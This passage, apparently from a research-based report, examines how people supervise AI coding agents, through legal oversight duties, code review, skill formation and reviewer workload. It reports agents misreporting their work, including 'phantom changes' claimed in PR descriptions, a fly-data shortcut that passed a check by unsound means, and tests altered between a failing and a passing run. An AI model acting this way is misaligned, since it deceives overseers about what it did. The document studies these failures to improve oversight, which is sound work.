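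These duties are mostly to supervise people who use AI. The ABA did not describe the AI itself as an assistant, but some states have made the comparison. Florida's ethics opinion treats the standards for nonlawyer assistants as a useful guide, and the Texas opinion compares the risks of AI to those of relying on "inexperienced or overconfident" assistants.

The ABA sets no fixed amount of checking because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer tests a contract-summarising tool on a small set of documents, finds the summaries accurate, and so does not necessarily have to check every later summary by hand. A junior earns trust in a similar way, but the results of *Humanity's First Exam* are a reason for caution about this approach, since a small trial can easily miss rare failures. The ABA holds the lawyer fully responsible for the work, whatever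 level of review the lawyer chooses.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known court sanction for unchecked AI output, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 on two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief that cited court opinions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. The penalty was for more than a failure to check, because he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly by standing by the cases after the court questioned them. Vaquill reports that from 1 January 2027, a new California law will require lawyers to personally verify every citation they file and to tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document.

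Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of AI systems classed as high-risk must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking.

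This list is similar to Passi and Singh's four conditions of knowledge, observation, control and intervention, but Article 14 does not limit how much work one person may have to oversee. The article probably does not apply to most coding agents, because it covers only high-risk systems. That category consists of particular uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in certain regulated products.

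The article does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticises the provision on automation bias for focusing on providers, when the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. It also examines how hard the duty would be to enforce. A provider can display a warning, but proving whether a reviewer remained aware of the danger would be difficult.

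### The moral crumple zone

Passi and Singh think AI agents make people more likely to be blamed for failures they could not have prevented, because people remain formally accountable for work while losing sight of how the agent made its decisions. They call this position a "moral crumple zone" and the person in it a "liability sponge". The person absorbs the blame and so protects the organisations that built or deployed the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

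Suppose a shop requires a clerk to approve every refund an agent proposes. The agent proposes 400 a day, which leaves the clerk a little over a minute for each. The screen shows the customer's name and the amount, but not earlier refunds on the same order. One day the agent refunds a single order 30 times, in small amounts, and the log records the clerk's approval each time. The clerk could have refused, but didn't have enough information or time to tell which refunds were wrong.

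The lawyers in *Mata* could have prevented the failure by looking up the cases before filing. One way to judge whether a reviewer could have prevented a failure is to ask whether a careful person with the same information, time and authority would have done so. If not, punishing the reviewer will do little to prevent the next failure.

The junior-colleague analogy can obscure who is responsible for a mistake. When a human junior makes a serious mistake, they can explain what happened, and the organisation can ask whether the training, instructions or supervision was at fault. With an agent, the supervisor may be the only person available to answer for the mistake. People can then blame the agent, as one organisation did when it said "Kevin made a mistake", or put all the blame on whoever clicked "approve".

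Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the responsibility. Builders would make it easier to trace a result to the steps that produced it. Organisations would assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it, and would secure access to incident records and an independent review. For the clerk, that could mean fewer requests, a screen that shows earlier refunds, and the right to suspend the agent. These proposals come from fieldwork, and the researchers have not tested whether they reduce failures or make blame fairer.

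### Training the next reviewer

Reviewing a junior colleague's work helps train someone who may be reviewing other people's work in a few years, whereas correcting an agent does not. If agents also take over the work juniors used to learn from, organisations could run short of people able to check agents. How likely this is depends on what people learn when they work with AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write the full solution. All participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

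Participants who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who had not averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations, and if AI had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred trials. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer most needs to find faults in an agent's code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they encountered more errors and had to fix them themselves.

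The AI group was not significantly faster either. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The four who left all the coding to the AI finished soonest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result scored 86%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the comparison is only suggestive.

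The trial lasted about an hour and measured what people knew immediately afterwards. More than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so it didn't study juniors specifically, though AI users scored lower at every level of experience. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because handing work to an agent takes less thought than writing questions.

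Another randomised trial found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

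The model was probably not the reason for the difference, since the students' ChatGPT accounts also ran on GPT-4o. The way people used it is a more likely explanation. Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and these students kept their advantage. The 9% who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of students without AI. The subjects also differed, and reading an explanation may help someone learning facts about carbon capture more than someone learning to find bugs.

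Further studies fit this account. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and found that those who showed signs of using AI in place of practice improved more slowly, except for users who had qualified for elite contests. The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the slower improvement.

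How much people learn from using AI may also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not that of juniors. If that holds in other fields, using AI would do less to teach junior staff, who most need to learn.

Delegating a whole task to an agent resembles the kind of AI use from which people learned least in these studies. An organisation that wants reviewers in future could have juniors do some work by hand, or explain an agent's code before anyone accepts it. It would also need to test them without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people did worse after losing AI help than their assisted performance had suggested. A manager who judges juniors by AI-assisted work may promote them to reviewer too early.

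Seniors may also have fewer chances to notice the gaps. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, 12 of 13 accounts described AI as having taken over questions about how to implement something or which library to use. Questions about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture still went to senior colleagues.

### Two objections to the analogy

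Some critics think the junior-colleague analogy credits agents with human qualities they lack. *Management is the wrong analogy for LLM augmentation*, a blog post by a programmer who has managed people, describes a good manager as someone who cares about staff and helps them grow in their careers. A language model has no career and no wish to improve. Rewording a request until a tool produces the wanted output is reasonable, but treating an employee that way would be demeaning. The post recommends thinking of an agent as a tool. It considers an outsourcing agency a slightly better comparison than an employee, but still a flawed one because the agency's staff would learn.

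A supervisor who expects an agent to mature may relax the checks after a few months, even though the agent has not improved.

Others think "junior" underrates what agents can do, a view Mollick came to share. A supervisor who thinks of an agent as a junior may dismiss a valid criticism, such as the one GPT-5 Pro made of Mollick's paper, because of its source.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that it was only meant to guide how much to check. Mollick called it "very loose" from the start. *15+ years of working with coding agents*, by the programmer who began the database RavenDB, compares an agent to a junior developer "who is also a savant", with vast knowledge and surprising gaps. This version no longer implies that agents can do only junior work. The piece argues that nobody expects perfect code from a person at the first attempt, so a supervisor should not reject agents for needing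 several rounds of review. The rounds are also easier with an agent, because the work comes back while the supervisor still has the problem in mind.

That is a fairly good answer to the charge of underrating agents, and it is a reason to check a new agent's work closely, but it doesn't help a supervisor decide when to check less. Supervisors can ease off with a junior who has learned from earlier corrections, fails in predictable places and admits to doubts. With an agent they need other grounds, such as a failure rate measured on the same kind of task with the same model and settings, and a limit on the damage that a missed error could do.

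## Reviewing finished work

Reviewing finished work is the method closest to what senior developers already do for juniors, and in software it usually means reading a pull request. It removes the problem of speed, because the proposed change waits until somebody accepts it, but it can't prevent anything the agent did along the way, such as deleting branches on a shared server. Scale and opacity remain problems, because someone still has to read the change, and the change alone doesn't show how the agent arrived at it.

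### Working through a pull request

Suppose the agent that was asked to correct the online shop's invoice dates submits a pull request that changes 140 lines in four files. In the description, the agent writes that invoices now use the customer's time zone and that all tests pass. A careful reviewer would look at the original request, the size of the change, its risky parts, the tests and the trace before deciding what to do.

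The reviewer should reread the brief before reading the agent's description, because the description may be wrong. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,247 pull requests by agents. The most common mismatch between description and code was a "phantom change", meaning work that the description claimed but the code did not contain. On the invoice job, rereading the brief shows that the agent was told to stop and ask if a profile had no time zone, but the new code uses the shop's time zone instead. Checking against the brief cannot reveal what the brief left out. If the supervisor forgot that refund notes also carry dates, the agent can meet every requirement and leave those dates wrong.

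The list of changed files shows the scope of the change. The invoice function and its tests belong there, but this agent has also edited a shared date routine that the shipping labels use. The reviewer can ask for that edit in a separate pull request, though agents don't always manage this. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports a 16-turn conversation in which an agent offered to make a separate pull request and then said it could not create one.

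Larger changes take longer to read and tend to contain more problems. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 bug fixes by five agents and found that some agents seemed to introduce more quality issues mainly because their changes were bigger. But a small change is not necessarily safe, since changing one digit of a time offset can put the wrong date on every invoice.

The reviewer should spend the most time reading the parts where a mistake would be serious or hard to notice. Here those are the time conversion, the handling of missing time zones, and whatever prevents the shop from reissuing old invoices. The reviewer can also work through a few cases by hand, such as an order placed on the night the clocks change. This can expose faults that no test covers, but only in cases the reviewer thinks of. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the accounts department sorts payments by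 invoice date won't ask how the change affects the department's reports.

In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) asks whoever submits a change to prove it works in two ways, by seeing the code do the right thing themselves and by including an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. The reviewer can repeat both checks. The Auckland test should fail when the fix is removed, and if it still passes, it isn't testing the fix. The London test passes either way because it is meant to catch an overcorrection. The reviewer should also check whether the agent has edited any existing tests, and should keep in mind that even good tests can miss errors in cases they don't cover.

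The trace is most useful for learning what can't be seen in the code, and can show whether the agent reran the tests after its last edit and what it was doing when it changed the shared date routine. It is a poor guide to the agent's reasons, and reading all of it may take longer than reading the code.

The reviewer can accept the change, ask for corrections or reject it. Because the reviewer may have to explain the code later, understanding why it works is a stronger reason to accept it than failing to find anything wrong.

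Every correction needs a new review. If the reviewer asks the agent to handle missing time zones as the brief required, the agent may also rewrite the conversion that the reviewer had just checked. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues felt they had to review the whole change again each time, because the agent might have altered several places, sometimes needlessly. Comparing the new version with the last one helps, but unchanged lines can behave differently if the code they depend on has changed, so the reviewer also has to repeat the tests and the critical cases. If the first review takes 40 minutes and each repeat takes 20, three corrections bring the total to 100 minutes.

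### What experienced developers do

Few people review everything this thoroughly. The June 2026 study by Dhanorkar and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what they do instead. The researchers interviewed the 17 developers by video for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience, 12 used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

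The developers described four forms of oversight. First, some set up controls before a task, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Second, they planned with the agent, broke the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the hardest few lines themselves. Third, they monitored the run, though rarely. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it only glanced. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The fourth form, reviewing the finished work, was the one they discussed most.

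The researchers suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. They warn that a quick glance is a poor way to follow long or complex tasks, so the finding may not hold for people who give agents a day's work at a time.

How closely the developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Reviewing was slow partly because the developers had not written the code. One who wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the agent's code was organised.

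### Four shortcuts in review

The developers used four shortcuts to save time. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The study didn't measure how many errors developers miss with each one, but it's fairly clear when the shortcuts would fail.

Several developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One looked at the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and did not care what the agent did while carrying it out. Relying on the plan fails when the agent departs from it, or when it is too vague to rule out a bad method. For example, a plan to "use the time zone in the customer's profile" leaves open what happens to customers whose profile has no time zone.

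Another shortcut was to take passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that people could treat the code as a "complete black box" and stop reading it if they could guarantee that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee. The invoice tests fell short because they used only orders from March. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also make the same mistake in both.

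Developers skimmed too, glancing at function names, lists of files or the agent's summary of its changes. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is likely to miss a small error in plausible code, such as the one-frame shift in the fly laboratory. One developer checked that the agent's work matched its stated reasoning, which would not help if the reasoning was wrong. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. This gives a useful overview, but the agent may omit from the diagram whatever it omitted from the code.

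Deferring to the agent in an unfamiliar area is probably the riskiest shortcut, because the reviewer is unlikely to notice an error. One developer said of an unfamiliar code library, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". The researchers see signs of automation bias here. One developer gave two agents the same task and trusted the result more if they agreed. This is better than asking one agent, but both may share a misconception.

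### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, all in projects that at least 100 users had starred. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI agents, and a person took a visible part in the remaining 16%.

These figures partly reflect the projects the agents worked in. In some of those projects, people had also submitted pull requests, and the researchers compared 9,616 by agents with 5,574 by people. A person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

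A change with "no recorded review" may still have been reviewed, because a maintainer (one of the people who run a project) can read and merge it without leaving a comment. But the study counted even a comment like "LGTM" (looks good to me) as human review. The researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and the data come from 2025, so habits may have changed.

*On Autopilot* (2026) looked at pull requests that people had written with AI. Of the merged pull requests, 79% had received no review or comment from anyone else. The person who worked with the AI may have checked the code carefully, but they would have been reviewing their own work.

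The difference is clearer in what human reviewers write. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in 300 open-source projects. They compared 6,519 review conversations that people had started about agents' code with 116,874 about code by people. Questions asked to understand the code or the reasons for it made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human code but only 17% on agents' code. The conversations about agents' code were also 11.8% longer. After the first round of human comments, 47.6% of conversations about human code ended in a related change to the code, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. These figures leave out later changes, and two thirds of the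 conversations about agents' code continued with a reply from an agent. Still, reviewers seem to need more exchanges with an agent to get a change made.

### Whether reviewers are stricter with AI

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI's code less, 24% trusted both equally, and 11% trusted the AI's code more.

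| Practitioners' answers | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Usually satisfied once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Usually satisfied once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Withhold approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who is responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

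The answers about tests are compatible, because reviewers can use tests more on AI-written code and still be less willing to approve it on the basis of passing tests. Practitioners did not report using more methods of checking overall for AI-written code, but they relied less on the author's explanation and more on running the code themselves.

Of 225 respondents asked what made AI-written changes harder to approve, 158 described them as harder. The most common reason, given by about 40% of those 158, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project or its field. About 29% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't. The question assumed that approval was harder, so these answers are better evidence of why people find it hard than of how many do.

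People's behaviour may also differ from what they report. In the Microsoft experiment with 447 engineers, an AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated code. Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. A reviewer may intend to be strict with AI and still let through a mistake in complex code.

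### What a merge proves

The share of an agent's pull requests that projects merge gives a supervisor weak evidence of quality, partly because many merges have no recorded review.

The merge rate depends on what people ask the agent to do. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail* (2026), projects merged 75% of Claude Code's documentation changes but only 50% of its refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). An agent that mostly writes documentation could therefore look better than one that does harder work. Unmerged changes also tended to be larger and to fail more automated checks, so a merge may partly mean that the change was small and passed the checks.

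A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of agents' rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Projects may turn down good code because they don't want the feature.

*Beyond Bug Fixes* looked only at merged changes and concluded that a merge does not reliably reflect the quality of the code. Most of the new problems it found were poor structure or style. Bugs were less frequent but often severe.

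Outcomes after the merge are more informative. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days to see how often projects reverted (undid) them. Projects reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and changes by Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's. By this measure, agents' merged code is not generally worse than human code. However, reverts include only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. The subtitle of *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), "How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict", suggests that results also depend on the measure.

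### A right answer by the wrong method

An agent's work can be merged, or its result can be correct, even if its method was unsound. In the fruit-fly case that Passi and Singh describe, a laboratory was testing agents on routine analysis. One agent passed although it had taken a fly with plenty of data and in effect copied that fly's figures for all the others in the group.

Suppose five flies average 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second with the light on, so the group average is 10. An agent that used only the third fly would also report 10 and pass the check, however tight the tolerance. If it had used only the fifth fly, it would have reported 14 and failed.

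The real agent produced a tidy file, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. Ryo, the lead researcher, later called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The method matters because the agent might use it again on a group where the chosen fly is unusual. The method also discards the differences between flies, which scientists need to tell whether the light affects flies in general or only a few.

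A better output check could have caught this shortcut. If the laboratory had required a separate average for each fly, identical figures would have looked suspicious. But someone has to anticipate the shortcut to design such a check.

### What a trace can answer

Reviewing how an agent worked can be slow because there may be thousands of words to read. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes two questions that Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, failed. Both came from the easiest level of a standard test for AI assistants. The agents produced 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, and gave a wrong answer to a question about presidents' birthplaces. They produced 71 messages, totaling 6,368 words, on a question about a baseball player's 1977 season.

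Anyone with the answer key could reject these results in seconds, but they had to search the log to find the mistake. Five Microsoft developers interviewed for the study said they saved all the messages to one text file and read it afterwards. Agents often made a reasonable plan and carried out the first few steps correctly, then got stuck on one step, which disrupted the rest. A reviewer who reads only the beginning and end of a log could miss that step.

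Reviewers benefit from opening the trace with a particular question in mind. Estes and colleagues took a list, drawn largely from research on human authors, of what reviewers need to know and worked out what an agent's trace could contribute. The table summarises their findings and adds what a reviewer would still have to judge.

| Reviewer's question | What the trace contains | What the reviewer must still judge |
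|---|---|---|
| Which agent, model and prompt produced this? | All three | Nothing |
| Was the change necessary? | Whether the agent saw the fault occur before its first edit | Whether the fault was worth fixing |
| Why did the agent do it this way? | The reasoning it wrote before each edit | Whether that reasoning is accurate |
| Is there a better solution? | Edits it tried and abandoned | Solutions it never tried |
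| Did it consult the surrounding code? | Files it read and search results it never opened | Whether it missed anything important |
| What else could the change affect? | Whether it looked for other uses of the edited code and tested them | Effects outside the project |
| Is there good evidence that it works? | Checks run after the last edit, their results and who wrote them | Whether they cover the risky cases |
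| Is the description accurate? | Events that support or contradict it | Claims that no event can settle |
| Should this be several changes? | Which edits served which part of the task | Whether the parts belong together |
| Does it need a specialist? | Nothing | The whole question |

The reviewer can get a direct answer from the trace only to the question of which agent, model and prompt produced the change. For most other questions, the reviewer has to interpret clues in the trace. It is particularly useful for checking tests, because "all tests pass" may refer to the project's own tests or to a script the agent wrote a minute earlier. The trace can also show whether the agent changed a test between a failed run and a successful one.

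Reviewers cannot get specialist knowledge from a trace. The fly agent's shortcut was visible in its trace, but only a reviewer who knew that the laboratory averages each fly's data first could recognise it as a mistake.

Estes and colleagues propose attaching a short summary to each pull request, with every item linked to its source step in the trace. The summary would label the agent's reasoning as the agent's own explanation, separate from recorded facts such as test results. They have not yet tested the idea on reviewers, but their main measure will be the review's miss rate, or how often people approve incorrect changes.

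## When agents produce more than people can review

Reviewing a junior colleague's work is practical largely because reading code is faster than writing it. If a junior takes two days over a change that a senior can review in 40 minutes, a senior reviewing for eight hours a day could keep up with 24 juniors. Agents can write code faster than people can review it. An agent that finishes a similar change every ten minutes produces 48 in eight hours, enough to occupy four full-time reviewers. With fewer reviewers, changes will wait, or people will read them less carefully or not at all.

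Many software teams say they feel this pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Half the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. But the survey had only 377 respondents, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it's a weak guide to how common the problem is.

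### A reviewer's queue

Delays become serious well before a reviewer runs out of time. Suppose one reviewer can complete an average of *m* reviews per day, and an average of *a* changes arrive per day. The changes arrive at random moments, and some reviews take much longer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the mean time from submission to completed review is 1/(*m* − *a*) days.

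A reviewer who needs 40 minutes on average can complete 12 reviews in an eight-hour day. If 9 changes arrive each day, a change takes 2 hours 40 minutes to get through review, including the wait. If 11 arrive, it takes a full working day, although arrivals have risen by less than a quarter. If 13 arrive, the backlog grows by about one change a day.

Even with 11 arrivals, the reviewer has 40 minutes to spare on an average day. The wait is long because the reviewer can't carry over unused time from quiet hours and has little spare time to catch up when several changes arrive together.

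Corrections make this worse because each corrected change has to be reviewed again. If a quarter of all reviews end in a request for correction, and repeat reviews take as long as first ones, 9 new changes a day require 12 reviews. That fills the day of a reviewer who can do 12, even though first reviews alone would leave a quarter of it free.

Real backlogs rarely grow forever, because people work late, ask a colleague to help, skim, or approve changes unread. The formula describes the pressure on a reviewer but can't predict which of these they will do.

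### The weak-link model

Economists use a similar idea to explain why faster coding may not lead to much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, divides software production into six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with further effort, such as review, coordination and design decisions. If people cannot increase their effort at one stage, that stage becomes a weak link and limits the final output, however much work reaches it.

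How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, abundant code can largely make up for scarce review, but as it approaches 0, extra code becomes useless without a matching increase in human effort. The researchers' results are consistent with an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means neither can replace much of the other.

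Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays fixed. The model then multiplies the next stage's output by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the weight of the incoming work relative to the effort applied to it. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. As an illustration rather than an estimate from the paper, suppose the two inputs have equal weight (θ = ½) and the AI input increases tenfold. Output is then multiplied by (½ × 10⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a rise of about 26%.

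Doubling the AI input would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by at most 26%. If that 26% gain passed through another stage of the same kind, it would shrink to about 10%. But if people doubled their own effort while the AI input rose tenfold, output would be about 2.5 times its original level. In this model, once code is plentiful, adding human effort raises output far more than adding code.

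Demirer and colleagues measured the effects at each stage by combining the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 with records of their AI tool use. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of the study may have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

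| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone because they cannot release software themselves. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

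Review can explain only part of this pattern. Most of the fall comes between lines of code and commits, before anyone submits a pull request. Agents can easily produce many lines that add little. Releases also depend on testing, design and decisions about when to publish.

The model also assumes that AI output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. In practice, open-source projects merge many pull requests from agents with no recorded review. A team that skips review can exceed the model's limit, but it risks merging faults that a reviewer would have caught.

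### What happened inside firms

Chen and Stratton, economists at Harvard, measured review directly in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026). They used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. They assumed that all the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

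Their November 2026 update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, from January 2021 to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) sets out the update's main figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Completed tasks in Jira, a program for tracking work, rose by 13.7%, a result of borderline statistical significance.

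Changes took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval, because they waited longer for a reviewer and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments per change. In the August version of the paper, a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. The reviewer in the queue example would therefore face more arrivals, longer reviews and more repeat reviews at the same time.

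Firms responded by moving people to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams with too much to review simply approve it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now thinks review works as a safeguard under heavy load. He adds that firms that pay to track their engineers are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug-report counts may miss serious outages.

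The estimate of finished work is not yet stable. In August, using data from 718 firms through March 2026, Chen and Stratton found no significant increase and ruled out one above 12%. The November estimate is 13.7%, just above that limit. Agents may have become more useful in the added months, or the change in the sample may have affected the estimate.

Pull requests rose by 150% in Demirer and colleagues' study and by 36% in Chen and Stratton's. Much of the difference probably comes from whom they counted. Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers who had adopted AI tools, whereas Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms, including employees who seldom used them. The 150% also adds up the effects of three generations of tools, while the 36% is for agents alone. Developers may also behave differently on public GitHub projects than at companies.

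In both studies, finished work rose less than half as much as pull requests. In the first, a 150% rise in pull requests came with a 30% rise in releases. In the second, a 36% rise in pull requests came with a 14% rise in completed tasks. The second gap may be smaller because teams can put more completed tasks into each release instead of releasing more often. Neither study was randomised, so developers and firms that adopted AI may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

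### Slower review or less of it

The firms in Chen and Stratton's study mostly kept reviewing and accepted the delay. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a different response at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Reviewers then handled about twice as many pull requests and approved more of them without comment. The goal may have contributed, since asking for corrections delays a merge.

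Public projects also show less review where volume is high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share stayed steady as agents spread. For "fleet operators", contributors who submit unusually large numbers of pull requests, the share fell below 30%. Pull requests with signs of AI use were reviewed somewhat less often than the rest, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. Volume may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote the code.

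Agents may not be the direct cause of lighter code review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in projects with no agent activity. The same developers also wrote much longer pull request descriptions and tested somewhat more, which makes it harder to argue that they had simply become careless.

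### Growth at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures suggest how far code production can exceed what people can read. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be a peak. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

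If each change took ten minutes to review, the May volume would require 52 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing 17,000 changes a day would require about 354 people, and 30,000 would require 625. These figures leave no time for other work or repeat reviews, and ten minutes is a quarter of the time allowed in the queue example.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Many pull requests, it said, were skimmed rather than read closely. By October, the company said its main bottleneck was the infrastructure for storing, building and testing code.

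*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes one team, which keeps its code separate from the rest of the company's, that handed most of the code reading to AI reviewers and made mistakes easier to undo. Between June and September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%.

That is a good result, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share of reverts fell by exactly 40%, the team had 20% more reverts. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the software company Honeycomb, reports that merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 and that incidents grew roughly in proportion. Even if each change is as safe as before, the engineers who respond to incidents have more than twice as many to handle. Both companies were describing their own work, and Anthropic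 also sells an AI reviewer.

### Ways to reduce the load, and who pays

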